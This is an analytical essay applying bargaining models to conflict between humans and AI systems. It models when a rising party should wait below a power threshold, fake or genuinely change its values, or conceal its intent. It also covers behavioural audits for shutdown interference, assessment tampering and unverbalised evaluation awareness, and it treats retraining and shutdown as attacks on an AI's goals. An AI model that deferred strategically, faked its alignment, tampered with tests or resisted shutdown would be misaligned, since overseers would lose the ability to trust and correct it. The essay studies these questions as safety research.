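A party that changes its values crosses immediately. The adversary accepts the change as real with probability *r* and leaves the party alone. Otherwise, it strikes at once. A share *a* of the party's gains still goes to its original aims. Safe crossing is worth 30, so the change is worth 30 × *a* × *r* by the party's original values. Changing values beats waiting when *ar* is greater than *V*/30.

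| Chance of lapse per period (*q*) | Chance of a strike per period (*s*) | Value of waiting | Change is better if *ar* exceeds | Acceptance needed if *a* is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 19.5 | 0.65 | 81% |
| 2% | 0 | 13.1 | 0.44 | 54% |
| 10% | 10% | 12.7 | 0.42 | 53% |
| Never lapses | 0 | 10 | 0.33 | 42% |

A 10 percent risk of a strike in each period reduces the value of waiting about as much as making the lapse five times less likely. If the strike and the lapse each have a 10 percent chance per period, the strike comes first slightly more than half the time.

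Only the product of *a* and *r* matters. A party that keeps 90 percent of its gains and has a 50 percent chance of convincing the adversary does as well as one that keeps 50 percent and has a 90 percent chance. When one number is higher, the other is usually lower, because an adversary will more readily believe a change that makes the party give up more of its gains.

The formula underestimates the payoff from value change because it assumes that the party crosses the threshold before it knows whether the adversary believes the change. A party that announces its change and waits for a reply can stay below the threshold if the adversary rejects it. With *a* at 0.8, *q* at 10 percent and no risk of a strike, waiting after a rejected change is worth (1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 24)/0.19, or 16.6. The change is then worthwhile if the chance of acceptance is above 39 percent, compared with 81 percent when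 the party crosses first. This holds only if the failed attempt doesn't make the adversary more suspicious.

### The adversary's side of the calculation

The largest omission is that *s* varies with what the adversary foresees. A constant *q* already favours waiting, because the adversary never learns which chance to strike is its last.

Suppose a strike costs the adversary *K*, and a rival safely above the threshold would cost it *H*. If it never strikes, its expected loss *L* satisfies *L* = 0.9[*qH* + (1 − *q*)*L*], which gives

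*L* = 0.9*qH*/(0.1 + 0.9*q*).

The adversary does better to strike now if *K* is less than *L*. *L* is 0.15*H* when *q* is 2 percent and 0.47*H* when *q* is 10 percent. An adversary with a *K* of 0.3*H* therefore leaves the party alone when the lapse is likely to be far off and strikes when it is likely to be near. Waiting looks most attractive in the first row of the table, but the assumption of no strikes is also hardest to defend there.

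The two sides' calculations fit together closely. Without strikes, waiting is worth 10 + 20*x*, where *x* is the average present weight of the lapse, and the adversary's expected loss is *xH*. It tolerates the wait only if *x* is no more than *K*/*H*. So the most that a tolerated wait can be worth is

10 + 20*K*/*H*,

as long as *K* is less than *H*. At *K* = 0.3*H* the limit is 16, and value change is better whenever *ar* exceeds 0.53. If striking costs the adversary almost nothing, waiting is worth no more than permanent submission, and *ar* need only exceed a third. The cheaper the strike, the stronger the case for changing.

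The limit assumes that both sides discount the future equally and that the adversary knows *q* and is certain the party will cross. If the adversary were unsure of the party's plans, it would expect less harm and could tolerate a longer or more promising wait. An adversary that expects to become secure also has a smaller *H*.

A party that has changed its values also benefits when the adversary would lose something by striking. Suppose the adversary would lose *K* by striking, and would suffer harm *H* from the party if its values were unchanged but none if they had changed. The adversary then accepts the change if it thinks the probability of a fake is below *K*/*H*. When *K*/*H* is 0.3, it accepts the change even if it sees a nearly 30% chance that the change is fake.

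### Changes that cannot be undone

A party that expects to learn something soon has a reason to wait, because it can still change its values later but may be unable or unwilling to reverse a change.

Suppose *ar* is 0.6, so that changing now is worth 18. Next period the party will learn whether the threat has ended for good or will last forever, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the party waits one period, then crosses if the threat has ended and changes if it hasn't, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9(0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 18) = 22.6. If it could never change later, waiting would be worth only 19, so most of the advantage of waiting over changing now comes from being able to change later.

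The adversary wants the opposite, so anything that keeps the party free to change back lowers *r*. A change the party makes after years of refusing may also be harder to believe than an early one would have been.

### Whose values judge the result

The share *a* measures success by the party's original aims, which are fairly clear for a single agent. They are harder to define for a government, because leaders who agree to new national aims may keep their offices while other people give up what they cared about. The same change can therefore have a high *a* for the cabinet and a low *a* for a border province.

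The model also leaves out harm to anyone else. The adversary loses something by striking, and bystanders may lose a great deal. If the party's original aim was to rule its neighbours, a low *a* is bad for the party and good for nearly everyone else. The break-even values therefore show what is prudent for the party given its own aims, and an impartial observer would often prefer value change at a much lower *ar*.

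### Open restraint and concealed intent

A party that waits can say openly that it means to grow later, say nothing, or deny it. It may otherwise act the same way in all three cases, but they differ morally. If the party is open, the adversary can decide based on true information, and the two may still be able to bargain. If the party lies, the adversary holds back because of a false belief and may give up its only protection as a result.

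Arguably, a party owes no candour to an adversary that threatens it without justification. For example, a small country threatened by a larger one has some claim to keep its plans secret. This argument is a better defence of silence than of lying, and it gets weaker the more the adversary has to fear. If the party intends to dominate the adversary after the lapse, the adversary's threat is partly self-defence.

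Concealment also has strategic disadvantages. A lie with a 5 percent chance of exposure in each period has only about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten periods, and if it is exposed, the adversary learns something about the party's aims that it would not have learned from silence. Lying also harms parties whose values really have changed. Suppose an adversary accepts a claimed change of values only if the chance that it is fake is below 30 percent. If the share of false claims rises from 20 to 40 percent, the adversary goes from accepting every claim to rejecting every claim, including the 60 percent that are honest.

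Honesty about an intention to grow also carries a risk, since it gives the adversary a reason to strike. The honest party can reduce this risk by accepting a penalty that continues for some years after the lapse, as in Patell and Guest's escrow.

### Limits on power with a partial change of aims

The party can also combine restraint with a smaller change in its values. Suppose the adversary would lose 20 by striking and 50 if the party crossed the threshold with its values unchanged. With *q* at 10 percent, the adversary expects to lose 0.47 × 50, or about 24, by waiting, so it strikes. If the party comes to care enough about the adversary's security to halve the harm it would do, the expected loss from waiting falls to about 12, and the adversary does not strike.

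If this partial change leaves 90 percent of the later gains for the original aims, waiting is worth (1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 27)/0.19, or about 18. An unchanged party that the adversary strikes next period gets 1. A full change that left 60 percent of the gains and had a 90 percent chance of acceptance would be worth 16.2. Combining a partial change with waiting does best here because a modest change is enough to make waiting safe.

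Agreed limits on power make such a combination more practical. An adversary can verify the limits by counting ships or inspecting factories, and they still protect it if the change of aims turns out to be fake. The adversary can then relax the limits in stages as it gains confidence in the party's aims. Even a permanent limit may be a good bargain for the party if it is generous. A limit that allowed the party 2 per period from now on would be worth 20, slightly more than the best wait in the table.

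This arrangement is weakest once the limits end, because the adversary is then protected only by the party's change of aims. A change just large enough to satisfy the adversary while the limits also protected it may be too small afterwards.

### People and AI systems

Political scientists built these bargaining models for states. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies them to a possible conflict between people and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could replace human labour across much of the economy. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason about an opponent's choices, and are roughly as powerful as humans. He concludes that there would be a significant chance of war even if both sides acted rationally.

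AI systems are the rising side and people are the declining side. Goldstein expects AI systems to become more powerful as data and computing power grow, sometimes in sudden jumps, and perhaps faster as AI helps to improve AI. For a time, people can switch a system off or retrain it. A system that defers would behave acceptably while it is weak, whereas one that changes its values would come to share enough human goals that people would be safe when it is strong.

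*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models both shutting an AI down and reprogramming it as attacks, because either one stops the AI from pursuing its goals. Retraining that people see as a repair may therefore be as bad as an attack when judged by the system's original goals. A partial change in values may also fail to satisfy the system's owner. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company with a system whose goals overlap its own by 40 percent will want to replace it with one that overlaps by 80 percent. A system that has to match the best available replacement may be left with a very small *a*.

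### Better measurement and slower growth

Goldstein thinks people and AI systems would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. An AI system's odds of victory can't be calculated from its score on a multiple-choice test. There has never been such a war, the weapons would be unfamiliar, and AI systems may behave unpredictably outside the conditions of their training. People may also dismiss the idea that a machine could resist them at all.

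In the bargaining model, two sides may be unable to agree on a peaceful division if both are too confident of winning a war. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects to get 48 percent of the original stakes by fighting, so an even split is better for both. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each expects 56 percent, and no division can give both sides that much.

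Goldstein recommends better capability tests, war games, and research into how AI systems work internally. In the comparison model, good measurement mainly lowers *s* for a system that really is staying below the threshold, because the possibility of hidden arming is a reason to attack even the unarmed, as Debs and Monteiro found. If it lowered *s* from 10 percent to zero with *q* at 10 percent, the break-even value would rise from 0.42 to 0.65, which favours waiting. But people could also learn from the same measurements that their last chance to act is close, and if they know nothing about the system's aims, they may strike sooner.

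To address shifts in power, he proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. A lasting cap makes the lapse less likely, so *V* falls towards 10 and the break-even value towards a third. Waiting becomes less valuable, and a system gains more by genuinely changing its values, provided that people relax the cap for systems they have good reason to trust. The cap also gives people less reason to strike early. The difficulty is that companies and governments compete, and each may fear that others will exceed the limit.

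Goldstein also thinks it is hard to bargain over power itself. Letting a system improve itself a little shifts some power to it, and a system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement and says that compromise over off-switches would be unusually hard. This seems too pessimistic, because Chadefaux shows that two sides can trade power in a way that leaves the balance unchanged. For instance, people could permit more capable systems only as their own defences and means of control improved. Control can also come in degrees, since Salib and Goldstein themselves argue that an off-switch that works only with some probability would still help to keep conflict unattractive. However, both sides must be able to measure what they are exchanging, and sudden jumps in capability could upset the trade.

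The severity of a strike also matters. Human enemies sometimes keep wars limited by observing boundaries that both recognise, such as coastlines or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein doubts that people and AI systems would share such boundaries. In his example, limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1, while a side that escalates alone gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

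If people and AI systems could agree on limits, waiting would be less dangerous. Suppose that instead of destroying the party, a strike kept it below the threshold for good and left it with 10. With *s* and *q* both at 10 percent, waiting would be worth 16 instead of 12.7. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike, for example by separating civilian from military AI or giving AI systems their own territory. A territory might provide a boundary, but it would also give AI systems a base where they could become stronger.

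### Checking an AI system's values

If people could read an AI system's goals reliably, *r* would be close to 1 for a real change and close to 0 for a fake one. Miller and colleagues imagined a scanner that could do this, but nothing like it existed in late 2026.

A general test faces mathematical obstacles. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) surveys results showing that even simple properties of some neural networks are very hard to verify. One result, by Agarwal, concerns checking whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input. This is NP-hard for basic feed-forward networks, which means that no known method solves all large cases in a practical amount of time. For systems able to carry out any computation, no procedure can always give the right answer. These results concern the worst case, so it may still be possible, and useful, to verify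 a narrow property of a restricted system. But an adversary facing a permanent loss of power wants to know how the system will behave in situations nobody has listed.

In practice, developers test behaviour, and *ANCHOR* (2026) describes several automated tools for this. One of them, Petri, uses an AI model as an auditor. The auditor invents a scenario, simulates the software tools that the tested model tries to use, and talks with that model over many turns to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers have also built auditing agents that look for deception and hidden goals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 went through such an audit before its release.

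The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using Petri to audit models in 16 scenarios, with 20 audits of each, or 320 per model. Three scenarios tested whether a model would interfere with its own shutdown, and four tested whether it would tamper with an assessment that decided its future. A behaviour that occurs in one run out of seven would have about a 5 percent chance of not appearing in 20 runs. The results can also be hard to interpret. In one case that counted as tampering, a model broke a rule by reading a protected answer key, but its motive is unclear because it had worked out the answers beforehand and the key didn't change what it submitted.

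A more basic problem is that a model may notice the test. The Beam developers discarded audits in which a judge thought the model was aware of being evaluated. This removes the cases the judge can recognise, but a model may be aware without saying so. Researchers were still developing ways to study this, as the title of *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) indicates. A model organism here is an AI model that researchers build to have a trait they want to examine. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* reports that models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, possibly because they recognised the tests.

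Such audits are good at finding systems that misbehave carelessly. They are much less informative about a system that is deferring, because it would have a strong incentive to pass. People therefore can't yet grant a high *r* based on behavioural tests alone, and an AI system that had really changed its values might be unable to prove it.

### Legal rights as a reason for restraint

Salib and Goldstein propose making restraint worthwhile for an AI system, whatever it wants. They start from a game in which people and AI systems can each attack or leave the other alone. Mutual peace gives each side a payoff of 3,000, and mutual attack gives each 1,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack, although both would be better off at peace.

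They first consider a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Suppose people still make the system work for them but treat it well enough to give it 1,500, keeping 3,500 for themselves. This arrangement is stable because the system would get only 1,000 by rebelling and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone. But it depends heavily on the numbers. If a lone attack brought in 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be too little to give the system more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. People would also have a growing reason to withdraw the right as AI systems became more powerful.

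Salib and Goldstein therefore favour giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A system could then trade its work for computing power, to the benefit of both sides. If each side gains 3 from an exchange, 1,667 exchanges give it more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack. Courts can enforce many small contracts like these, but they can't enforce a contract in which each side agrees not to destroy the other, because no court would be left to hear the case.

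The figure of 1,667 ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more exchanges, but more exchanges aren't enough if the gains arrive too slowly. With a discount factor of 0.9 and one exchange per period, even an endless series is worth only 30. If 0.9 is the yearly discount factor, the two sides need about 167 exchanges a year for trade to be worth more than 5,000. Trade on the scale of a whole economy could easily exceed that rate.

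Peace also depends on mutual confidence, because attacking is still the best response to an expected attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that the much larger gains from trade make cooperation the natural choice. But if trade is worth only slightly more than 5,000, each side has to be about 99.9 percent sure that the other will cooperate. The required confidence falls to 50 percent when trade is worth 6,000 and to 17 percent when it is worth 10,000.

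Some evidence comes from human societies. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious violence in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, and an experiment in which Israelis who received stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In these cases each group continued to have something to offer the other, but AI systems may eventually do every job better than people.

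Salib and Goldstein answer with comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour will still pay an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its machines and use the chips for something more valuable. But if it was short of energy, which people also need, it might do better without people. Comparative advantage shows that trade can be worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on.

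If both sides can foresee when human labour will lose its value, cooperation may weaken before then. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the cooperative outcome they describe requires trade with no predetermined end. A system that trades peacefully until it no longer needs people would be deferring, although trade would make the wait more profitable.

In the running example, rights raise what the party gets below the threshold. If they raised it from 1 to 2, waiting with *q* at 10 percent and no strikes would be worth 24.7 instead of 19.5, and the break-even value for changing would rise from 0.65 to 0.82. Rights therefore give a system less reason to change its values. They may still make people safer, since the system would gain less by crossing the threshold and people would lose valuable trade by striking.

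The main objection is that trade lets a system accumulate the means to become dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that for systems of moderate power, war would otherwise come soon, so in most cases rights at worst delay it. They admit that the delay could be disastrous if the system used it to become too powerful to need peace. They would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and a requirement to disclose how the system uses computing power. Penalties can deter a system that owns property because it has something to lose, but they no longer deter it once people can't impose them, which is when a deferring system would act.

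Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late, partly to show that people mean to cooperate. They answer the worry that this could not be undone by arguing that people would probably unite to override the rights after a frightening incident. That makes an early grant safer for people but also makes the promise less credible, because a system that expects people to revoke its rights as soon as they are afraid has less reason to rely on those rights.

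*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving AI systems an inalienable right to own their weights, the learned numbers that determine their behaviour. It raises the objection that a very capable system might accept this arrangement at first only because it was the least risky option. Part of its answer is that AI systems would also need protection from one another. That need could restrain a system with powerful rivals, but it would do little to restrain a system without rivals or a group of systems that could agree to exclude people. Another proposal, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, concedes that giving legal rights to systems that show signs of misalignment appears risky and would probably be very unpopular.

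Critics also fear that giving AI systems rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that it would not, because the law already balances rights against one another and people can lose them after due process. It adds that systems might be less willing to cooperate if people could delete them at will. The argument is plausible for cases that develop slowly enough for a hearing. If people expected a system to become uncontrollable before the procedure ended, they would have a reason to start it early, on weaker evidence.
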